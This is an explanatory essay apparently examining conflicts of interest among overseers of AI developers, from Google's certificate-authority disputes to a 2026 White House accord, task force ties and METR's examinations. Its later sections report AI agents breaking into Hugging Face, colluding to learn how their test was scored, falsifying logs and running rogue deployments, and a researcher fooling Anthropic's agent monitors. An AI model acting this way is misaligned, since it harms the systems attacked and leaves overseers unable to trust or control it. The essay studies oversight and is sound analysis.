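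The request led to a public argument, which began with Thayer's *Google Trust Services Root Inclusion Request* (2018). Jake Weisz, a member of the public, wrote that Google was already "judge, jury, and executioner" and would now profit whenever it ruled against a large certificate authority. Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert, writing for himself, thought the concern was reasonable. He doubted that Google would ever remove its own authority, and pointed out that the plan against Symantec had exempted Google's certificates, some of which depended on Symantec.

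Sleevi, also writing for himself, answered that Apple and two other authorities had received the same exemption, and that Google had acted against Symantec even though Google's own services relied on Symantec. Fotis Loukos, who worked for another authority, recalled that Google had once frozen one of its own certificate logs for a lapse it had excused in two other companies' logs.

Almost everyone in this argument who had technical knowledge worked for a company with something to gain or lose. For example, DigiCert had bought Symantec's certificate business, and one of Google's fiercest critics ran a certificate authority that browser makers had stopped trusting.

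Mozilla's conduct is better evidence. It didn't sell certificates, and it had done its own investigation of Symantec. If Google had invented faults to help its new authority, Mozilla should have wanted a milder penalty, but Markham had proposed that the first stage begin in December 2017, more than four months before the date Google chose. Mozilla was not fully independent of Google, which contributed to its income, and Sleevi advised Mozilla's certificate programme. But anyone could look up the certificates on Ayer's list without trusting either company. Symantec's customers could also move to any authority, and DigiCert bought the business itself.

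Wayne Thayer, who handled Google's request at Mozilla, argued against banning browser makers from running certificate authorities. He preferred open discussion, in which he expected outsiders to notice any favouritism. Outsiders have caught some lapses. A complaint by agwa-bugs, in *Google Trust Services*, listed incident reports in which Google's authority had answered questions late or not at all, including one it had left unanswered for seven months. However, outsiders who object to favouritism cannot make Chrome remove Google's authority.

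### Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, another large certificate authority. In a statement quoted in *Chrome's Entrust Certificate Distrust*, Google cited six years of broken rules and unkept promises to improve. The ban applied only to certificates issued after a date in November 2024, so existing websites kept working until they needed a new certificate. This disrupted bystanders much less than the action against Symantec had.

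In 2025 Google did the same to Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, from about 1 August. Google's reasons, as quoted by The Stack, repeat the main sentences of the Entrust announcement almost word for word. A commentator in Security Magazine complained that Google had not explained the decision thoroughly, whereas Mozilla had explained in detail why it acted against Entrust. The commentator still expected the decision to prove right, and it may well have been. But an outsider cannot tell from a standard paragraph about a "pattern of compliance failures" whether Google would have removed a larger authority, or its own, for the same record.

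### Project Zero's deadline

Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to look for unknown security flaws in widely used software, whoever makes it. The team reports a flaw privately to the maker, which has 90 days to fix it. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes the details. The same deadline applies to Google's own products.

In January 2015 the Google team published a flaw in Windows 8.1 two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked Google to wait. Chris Betz, a senior manager in Microsoft's security response team, wrote that the decision felt more like a "gotcha" than a matter of principle, and that customers might suffer for it. He had a point, since attackers can use a published flaw, and some flaws take longer than others to fix safely. But if Google made exceptions, it would have to decide case by case which competitors had a good enough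 excuse, and a fixed deadline removes that discretion.

Google changed the policy for every company a month later. It allowed up to 14 extra days when a maker had already scheduled a fix, and stopped deadlines from falling on weekends or US public holidays. In 2020 the team began waiting the full 90 days by default, even when a fix arrived sooner. Since 2021 it has usually held back the technical details for 30 days after a fix that meets the deadline, to give users time to install it. In 2025 it began a trial in which, within a week of reporting a flaw, it announces the report and names the maker, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details.

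Google can apply the same deadline to every company and still choose whose products to search for flaws. By the team's own count, about a quarter of the flaws it reported under the deadline between 2019 and 2021 were in Microsoft's products and about a sixth were in Google's. The team does examine Google's software, but these shares don't show whether it searches every company's products equally hard, because companies sell different amounts of software and some of it is easier to break.

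### When to believe a rival

The best protection against a biased accuser is evidence that other people can check. Ayer had found Symantec's certificates in public logs, so Google's motives had little bearing on whether the certificates were faulty. Microsoft could likewise run Project Zero's demonstration on its own machines to see whether the flaw was real. The dental board, by contrast, had little evidence of harm, and its claim that whitening was dentistry rested on its own reading of the law.

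A right of reply matters most when an accusation is partly true. Symantec could not refute the main charge, but it showed that the 30,000 figure was weak and cleared itself of two other allegations. Publishing the reasons for an accusation makes such a reply possible, because a company can answer a list of dated incidents much more easily than a competitor's statement that it has lost confidence in the company.

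Equal treatment is harder to verify than it seems. The dental board's rule was openly unequal because it stopped only the dentists' competitors. But an overseer can also apply an equal rule unequally, by investigating some companies more closely or punishing them more heavily. How an overseer treats itself helps show whether it is being fair, so Loukos's example of the frozen log counts in Google's favour, while the exemption for Google's certificates needed an explanation.

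None of these features determines how severe a penalty should be. People who agreed that CrossCert had issued 127 faulty certificates could still disagree about whether Symantec should lose its certificate business. Google made that judgment while it was building its own certificate authority, and its power came from Chrome's popularity rather than a public mandate.

This suggests that the agency should trust Lab A with some questions about Lab B but not others. Lab A could show that an AI agent can take a forbidden action without Lab B's monitoring detecting it, give Lab B 90 days to fix the fault, and then publish the test for others to repeat. Its engineers' expertise would be useful, and their bias would do limited damage. But judging whether Lab B's managers knew of the weakness would require interpreting private messages. Outsiders could not check Lab A's answer, so the agency should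 not leave that question to Lab A.

### When competitors act together

Several developers could judge Lab B jointly, so that no single competitor's bias decided the result. In the United States this would create a legal problem, because the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. A company acting alone may usually refuse to do business with another, although a dominant company that does so can break the rules against monopolies. But if competitors agree to shut another company out, courts may treat the agreement as an illegal boycott.

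Two cases cited in the dental board ruling show how competitors can misuse safety and quality reviews. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, recruited about 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against plastic conduit. They won by four votes, and the Supreme Court refused to shield the leading company from antitrust liability. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), doctors at an Oregon clinic used a hospital's peer review process against a surgeon who had declined to join them and opened a competing practice. The doctors argued that the threat of lawsuits would discourage honest peer review, but the Court said that argument was for Congress to consider. Congress had already passed a law in 1986 that protects medical reviewers from damages if, among other conditions, they reasonably believe they are improving care and give the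 doctor a fair hearing.

Courts usually weigh the benefits of a shared safety standard against any harm to competition. A standard that is open to all companies and based on published tests is easier to defend than a private agreement to punish one company. In the Symantec case, the browser makers compared their plans in public. Mozilla described the outcome as a consensus, but Markham also asked Mozilla's community whether to accept Google's date or act sooner. Decisions that each company makes separately and explains openly are probably safer legally, though publicity alone does not make an agreement legal.

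Lab A and two other developers could therefore each test Lab B's monitoring and publish the results with fairly little antitrust risk. If they also agreed to stop selling Lab B computing power until it fixed the fault, Lab B could sue them, and they might lose even though the fault was real. A government agency with no stake in the market could lawfully impose the same condition if legislators had given it the power.

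## Who oversees AI developers now, and what ties do they have?

Congress has not put any federal agency in charge of overseeing AI developers. As of December 2026, American oversight of frontier AI developers rests mainly on a voluntary accord, a White House task force and an FTC inquiry, along with the work of government institutes and non-profit evaluators. Many of the people involved have worked for a developer, invested in one or later joined one. The public record establishes most of these ties but contains much less evidence about whether any of them changed a decision.

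### The accord of 29 September

President Trump and six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

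These companies are rivals with financial ties to one another. Google owns a large stake in Anthropic, and Nvidia sells chips to the other signatories and has invested in several of them. Of the two companies that declined, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic.

The accord has four steps. Each company is to adopt internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give its oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. An "independent external auditor" is to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee is to review the internal and external auditors' reports. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. OpenAI's board, for example, has had a safety and security committee since 2024.

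Trump defended self-policing partly by arguing that the models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to examine them. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse. The models' complexity is a good reason to use people with inside experience, but a weaker reason to let each company run its own oversight, since a public body could hire the same people.

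The White House announced no penalties for breaking the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". According to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, and Zuckerberg told reporters "this is a start". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom innovation needs. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

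### Who chooses the auditors

On 3 December the companies agreed to dates for carrying out the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the commitments that the White House published that evening:

| What each company is to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
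| Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check whether it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

The companies hire their own auditors, as the large audit firms did when they hired one another for peer review. They also write the internal standards for their controls, which are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor who checks a company only against its own standards could truthfully report full compliance even if those standards are weak. Deloitte's clean report on Andersen had a similar limit because it covered the firm's quality-control system and not the Enron audits.

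An outside auditor would probably have less reason than Deloitte did to fear retaliation, because the companies it audits would not audit it in return, but it would still want its contract renewed. Suppose an auditor makes $2 million a year from Lab B, and a critical report would cut its chance of renewal from 90% to 60%. The report would cost it an expected $600,000 in the next year alone. Financial auditors face the same pressure, but the SEC can punish them and investors can sue them. The accord contains no comparable threat, so an AI auditor's willingness to criticize a lab would depend on its professional standards and its concern for its reputation with other clients.

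Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, criticises this part of the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Her company could gain business if the government required auditors to be accredited. Her question is still fair, and readers can judge it without trusting her because anyone can see that the AI companies hire their own auditors.

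Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore hire an auditor by New Year's Eve, as required, and still have no finished audit a year later. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the accord leaves the consequences of non-compliance unclear.

The accord's first step also depends on managers listening to their own staff. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Duball, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months earlier and that the company had ignored them. If that is right, a new internal team would help only with more influence than those staff had.

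### The Super Intelligence Force

After the signing, Trump said that about ten people would watch over the whole enterprise, and that he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he instead announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his administration's name for AI, "super intelligence". It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Jay Clayton chairs it, with three vice-chairs.

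| Leader | Government post | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Chairman of the SEC; later chair of the board of Apollo, an investment company |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC | Solicitor general of Virginia; lawyer for the Senate's Republican leader |
| Emil Michael | Chief technology officer of the Pentagon | Senior executive at Uber; investor in technology companies |
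| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI and xAI |

None of the four came to government straight from a job at a frontier developer. Michael and Kupor have the closest ties to the industry, through investment. Kupor's old firm gains when OpenAI and xAI do well, and he spent years among people who fund such companies. Under Kwak's theory of cultural capture, those relationships could influence him even if he no longer had any money at stake. They could equally help him recognize when a developer is overselling its work, and there is no public evidence that they have affected his work on the task force.

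Clayton chaired the SEC when it fined KPMG over the leaked inspection lists and when it amended its auditor independence rules in 2020. He therefore knows better than most officials how a company can interfere with the people who inspect it.

Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members of the force. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, attended the meeting on 3 December. Before he returned to government in 2025, Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Meta, one of the accord's signatories, bought almost half of Scale after he left.

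The task force also has a conflict of obligation. Trump told it both to keep America in the lead in AI and to protect the interests of all Americans. Even an official with no shares or friends in the industry would have to choose between these duties if a safety measure slowed an American company. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same problem because it both promoted and regulated nuclear reactors. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

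Stan writes that the task force had no budget and no authority from Congress when Trump announced it. It adopted a charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). It then told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

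The warning is somewhat credible because the leaders have powers in their other jobs. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* describes an interview in which Michael promised to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that did not cooperate with the government. A company facing that threat has a strong reason to comply with the "voluntary" accord. But officials who can decide case by case whom to threaten also have wide discretion, which, according to Thompson, makes any private interest more dangerous.

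### Emil Michael's shares

Michael is the member of the task force with the best-documented financial ties to AI companies. The French technology site Developpez reports, in *Le responsable du Pentagone chargé de la politique en matière d'IA militaire*, that he sold several million dollars' worth of shares in xAI and the AI search company Perplexity while he was responsible for the Pentagon's AI policy. He also sold a stake in Brex, a financial technology company. The Pentagon says the sales followed its ethics rules, but ethics experts suspected a conflict of interest.

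Ethics rules often require officials to sell shares that conflict with their duties, so the sales may have been made to resolve a conflict. Selling ends an official's interest in the future price, but it does not remove the conflict that existed while he held the shares. A large profit is not evidence of misconduct, because AI companies were rising quickly in value for every investor.

The shares attracted more attention because of Michael's part in a dispute with Anthropic, which competes with xAI. Anthropic wanted to keep limits on how the military could use its model, Claude, including bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. In late February 2026, it moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

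Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, describes emails that a court later released, in which Michael and Amodei argued about these limits, not about whether the Pentagon could have access to the model. The emails record a real policy disagreement, which is some evidence against a purely financial explanation. Michael's superiors also took his side in public. A Pentagon official who had never owned xAI stock might well have made the same demands.

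The emails cannot rule out a subtler effect, such as an official with a stake in a competitor offering fewer compromises or losing patience sooner than he would have without it. Comparing Michael's negotiations with other suppliers would reveal more about bias than the size of his holdings does. It would show whether he accepted similar limits from xAI or was equally firm with every company.

### The FTC's inquiry

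The FTC, unlike the task force, has legal powers of its own. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over the risks their technology could pose to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The inquiry also covers METR, the non-profit evaluator. Stan says the inquiry is about AI agents that escaped from their testing environments. However, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the agency opened it before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue, so that incident cannot have been the original reason.

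At the end of September, Capelouto and Gold expected the agency to demand information from the companies within weeks. An investigation does not show that a company did anything wrong.

Ferguson leads the FTC and is also a vice-chair of the task force. Stan notes that he was in the room when the companies signed the accord. He has no known financial stake in any of the companies, but his two jobs call for different relationships with the same executives. As an investigator he may need to use their internal documents against them, while as a vice-chair he needs their cooperation with a voluntary programme.

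This arrangement raises suspicion whatever he does. If the FTC closes its inquiry, critics may think the companies received leniency in return for cooperating with the task force. If it brings a case against a company that has quarrelled with the administration, the company's lawyers may call it retaliation and quote Michael's threat about export controls. Neither suspicion would be evidence of wrongdoing, but the FTC could answer both more easily if someone outside the task force decided these cases.

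The inquiry also affects METR's position as an overseer. METR has its own ties to developers. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI. METR depends on developers for access, and it now also has to consider how a government agency might use its reports, including against METR itself.

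An FTC inquiry might establish whether evaluators are too close to the companies they examine. But it could also discourage the disclosures that oversight depends on. If METR finds a serious fault at a lab and publishes it, the FTC might ask why METR did not find it sooner. The prospect of such questions could give evaluators a reason to look less closely.

### From developers to government institutes

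When the UK and US governments set up institutes to test AI models, both recruited people who had worked for AI developers. At the UK's AI Security Institute, the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had worked on governance at OpenAI. In April 2024 the US AI Safety Institute appointed Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. He had led research at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions, and he left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center.

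Their former jobs could have made these people lenient towards old colleagues, or harsher if they left over disagreements about how the company handled safety. The public record shows where they worked, but not how they felt about it.

These ties matter more for the institutes' decisions about which models to test or how much of a critical report to publish than for their test results, which a developer can check by rerunning the test.

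### From government to developers

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology and national security in Joe Biden's White House, also went to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, left the White House for a think tank that August and has since moved to OpenAI.

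Kelly's move most resembles the situation in the patent study, because her institute tested models from the company that later hired her. The institute signed testing agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, so it treated them equally in that respect. But those agreements were public, and evidence from other fields suggests that overseers do favours mainly in decisions that few people see. To detect such favours, a researcher would have to compare how the institute worded its private feedback to the two companies, or how readily it agreed to their requests. No such comparison has been published, and there is no evidence that Kelly favoured Anthropic.

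Chhabra and Ball worked on policy and did not inspect particular companies. A policy official can still help a future employer, but usually by supporting a rule that helps many other companies too. Such a favour would be worth less to the employer and harder to tell from an honest opinion. Ball's time at the think tank between the two jobs also weakens any suggestion of a direct exchange, although people can keep in touch with a possible employer while working elsewhere.

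The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, keeps a list of such moves by former Biden officials, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026), published on 3 August and updated on 16 September. The group also covers Trump's circle in separate projects, including one on billionaires.

A list like this helps identify ties, but it cannot measure their effects. If it named 40 people, that would be a large share of 200 officials who had worked on AI, but a small share of everyone who had served in the administration. We would also need to know how many went to banks, universities or other technology companies. Even a high rate could mean that developers reward friendly officials, or that they need people who understand government. The evidence on bank regulators has the same weakness.

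### Funders, families and friends

Personal ties are harder to find than jobs, and outsiders can seldom check rumours about them. Some are public because the people involved disclosed them. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the work on AI safety, announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Its statement disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Christiano, were technical advisers to the foundation and lived in the same house as its director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

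The grant gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board, which made him responsible for overseeing an organisation that employed his future brother-in-law and two of his foundation's advisers. Open Philanthropy said openly that it expected most of the benefit to come from a closer partnership with OpenAI, through which it could influence the organisation's approach to safety, and less from the money itself.

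That is a reasonable defence, and friendship may have helped the foundation understand what OpenAI was doing. The foundation's disclosure let readers discount its judgment. But the disclosure did not change Karnofsky's relationships, and no one could tell from it how he would vote if the board had to discipline a member of his household.

The same ties later linked Karnofsky to a competitor. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic in 2021, and Karnofsky, who had married Daniela, left OpenAI's board that year. He joined Anthropic in 2025. Had he stayed on the board, ties that could have made him lenient towards OpenAI in 2017 could have made him hostile to it by 2021. An overseer's disclosures therefore go out of date when friends and relatives change jobs, even if the overseer's own job stays the same.

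When one foundation funds many of the groups that study and evaluate AI, those groups may hesitate to criticise it or the companies its staff are close to. They may also agree with the foundation because it chose to fund people who already shared its views. As with Kwak's bank regulators, it is impossible to tell these explanations apart from agreement alone.

A financial disclosure showed that Katie Miller, a podcaster married to White House deputy chief of staff Stephen Miller, held up to $1 million in xAI shares, according to Free Press Journal's *Podcaster Katie Miller Vilified ChatGPT For Nine Months*. A Washington Post analysis found that she had often attacked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini while praising xAI's model, Grok. She denied being paid for the posts and said they reflected her own views.

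She does not oversee AI companies, and her opinions may have led to the investment, since people often invest in products they already admire. But an overseer's family may hold similar stakes. The engineer's husband could still own shares in Lab A after she had sold hers, and an agency that asked only about her own investments would not find out.

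## What happened when insiders and rivals examined AI developers?

Rivals and outside evaluators have examined frontier developers several times since 2025, and four of these examinations have enough public documentation to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. The non-profit evaluator METR then examined four companies together in early 2026, investigated an incident at OpenAI that summer, and worked inside Anthropic for much of the autumn. The examiners found faults each time, but none of them could compel a company to answer questions. In METR's three examinations, the companies could also keep their secrets out of the published report.

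### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results on 27 August. Each used its own staff and tests, and no outside body chose the examiners or checked their work. Both companies relaxed some of their external safeguards so that the testers could see how the models behaved without them.

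When OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the models declined to answer up to 70% of questions meant to provoke false statements. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more false statements. The Claude models were good at following an operator's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting "jailbreaks", tricks for getting round a model's safety training.

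Anthropic tested o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It judged that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more willing to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests, including some about biological weapons. Every model except o3 was to some degree too eager to agree with users.

Each company therefore published something that made its competitor look better than itself. This is some evidence that rivals won't use safety tests only to hurt each other, although the commercial stakes were lower than they seem. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August and OpenAI had released GPT-5 two days later, so both reports covered models that customers were already replacing. Each company also knew that the other was about to report on its models. Either might have written a mild report out of fairness or in the hope of getting one in return, as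 with the large audit firms' reviews of one another.

OpenAI and Anthropic were competing hard for business customers. In early August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. But this access was at Anthropic's discretion, and a company in a more bitter dispute could have shut out its rival's safety testers too.

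Customers could already use the models, so outsiders could check many of the results by running similar tests. OpenAI warned against exact comparisons because each company knew its own models much better than its competitor's. Neither team examined how the other company monitored the AI agents it used internally, and neither read the other company's managers' messages. If Lab A tested Lab B's models in this way, the agency would learn how they behave but not what Lab B's managers knew.

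### Four companies in one report

For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR investigated whether AI agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", its term for a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part voluntarily. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, the companies gave METR access to the most capable models they had in internal use and to private information about how staff used them.

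METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Posing as a misbehaving AI, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would also read a model's written reasoning. If the monitors had been reading the researcher's notes, they would have caught the plan almost immediately.

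The test resembles what the engineer would do at Lab B. It embarrassed Anthropic a little, but the company could repeat each attack and fix whatever let it through, so neither side had to rely on the other's good faith.

Other conclusions depended more on trusting the companies. METR thought monitoring a model's reasoning was likely to work, partly because the companies said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. If a company had done so, its models' reasoning might look harmless while the models did something else. METR also used incidents that companies had reported to it privately, but it could not count any that a company had missed or withheld.

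A company could also withdraw from the exercise without METR announcing it. Suppose five companies had joined, and the one with the weakest monitoring had left after reading METR's private findings. The public would have seen a report on only the other four and might have assumed it represented the whole industry. Readers can't tell whether this happened.

METR acknowledged that its working relationships with the companies had affected some of its choices. Its next large investigation, at OpenAI, led METR to make a similar but more detailed admission.

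### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings and the terms they worked under in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, was on contract to METR.

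The three had planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and the company invited them back for two more days in early August. In their second report, they pointed out that the data was incomplete. OpenAI then gave them a fuller set of records and another two days in mid-August. They took no payment but used free computing credits worth roughly $400,000.

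The researchers found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how their test was scored. The evidence included more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long records of what individual agents did and thought. The three researchers didn't have time to read it all, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Some of the records were also unreliable, because agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of those the researchers evaluated.

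OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July. The terms excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's systems, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. Examining these topics would have shown whether OpenAI had any warning, how well it contained the problem and how its managers responded. The New York Times later reported that staff had raised security concerns months before the attack, but the investigators had no mandate to ask who had heard them.

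Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, criticised the terms, and there is plenty to object to. A company that picks the dates can leave out the most embarrassing events without withholding any documents from the period it chose. The exclusion also resembles the rule that kept Deloitte away from the Enron audits, since it hid the matters on which OpenAI was most likely to be at fault.

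Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement as an excellent precedent. They think it is very valuable for a company to bring in independent researchers while its own staff are still working out what happened, and they credit OpenAI with answering questions readily during an unusually busy period. The two return visits support their view, because a company that wanted only a quick endorsement would have had no reason to supply more data each time the researchers complained.

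Both sides have a point because they are judging different things. The report is good evidence about the agents but almost none about OpenAI's management. Without OpenAI's invitation, the public would probably have had only the company's own account of the agents. If the next company treats the report as a precedent, it may also expect to choose the dates.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR depends on good relationships with companies. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders after a serious incident, and they write that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

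The concern was reasonable, and few investigators would have admitted it so frankly. But it was also a secondary interest in Thompson's sense, even though it served the public rather than the researchers' finances. Their duty was to report accurately on one incident, and wanting to be invited to investigate others could conflict with that duty. They did not say which sentences they softened or by how much. They also made changes in response to OpenAI's comments on the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Any leniency would most likely be in those areas, but readers have only the final version and cannot see what changed.

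### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In its third large examination, METR asked whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff while the company was preparing to go public. During the assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

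METR's assessment of Anthropic was embedded, meaning that outside evaluators worked inside the company with access to its staff and internal records. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees worked in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Together they did the work of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

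METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called that judgment substantially uncertain.

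*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the headline estimate was the judgment of most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment. Readers would need the evidence to judge whether the majority or the dissenters had the better case, and most of the best evidence is missing.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR lists the kinds of evidence it could not describe. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, these include important intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

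Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A detailed account of how a leading company speeds up its research would help competitors, and people who worry about the pace of AI have reason not to spread it. But the redactions would also protect Anthropic if the hidden evidence were embarrassing. METR's staff saw that evidence and could publish their main conclusions, so readers are relying on METR's judgment as well as Anthropic's. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

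METR planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part of the review midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The split would have been useful to know because a company can exaggerate its commitment to safety more easily in statements than in how it allocates computing power. Anthropic might have stopped the check to protect a commercial secret, save staff time or avoid a bad result, and the public has no way to tell which.

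### METR corrects Anthropic's report

Anthropic had published its own account of the same subject in August 2026. According to Brinsa, the public version described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

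METR worked out from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but it would also have fit a figure of 1.2.

Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models, so it is unclear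 whether METR's review influenced the statement.

This correction was possible only because METR could compare Anthropic's public statements with its private writing. Testing a finished model would not have revealed the difference. The engineer would need to make the same kind of comparison at Lab B, between the company's public assurances about its monitoring and its managers' messages. Unlike METR, she would also have to ask who had known what.

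### Who could change METR's reports

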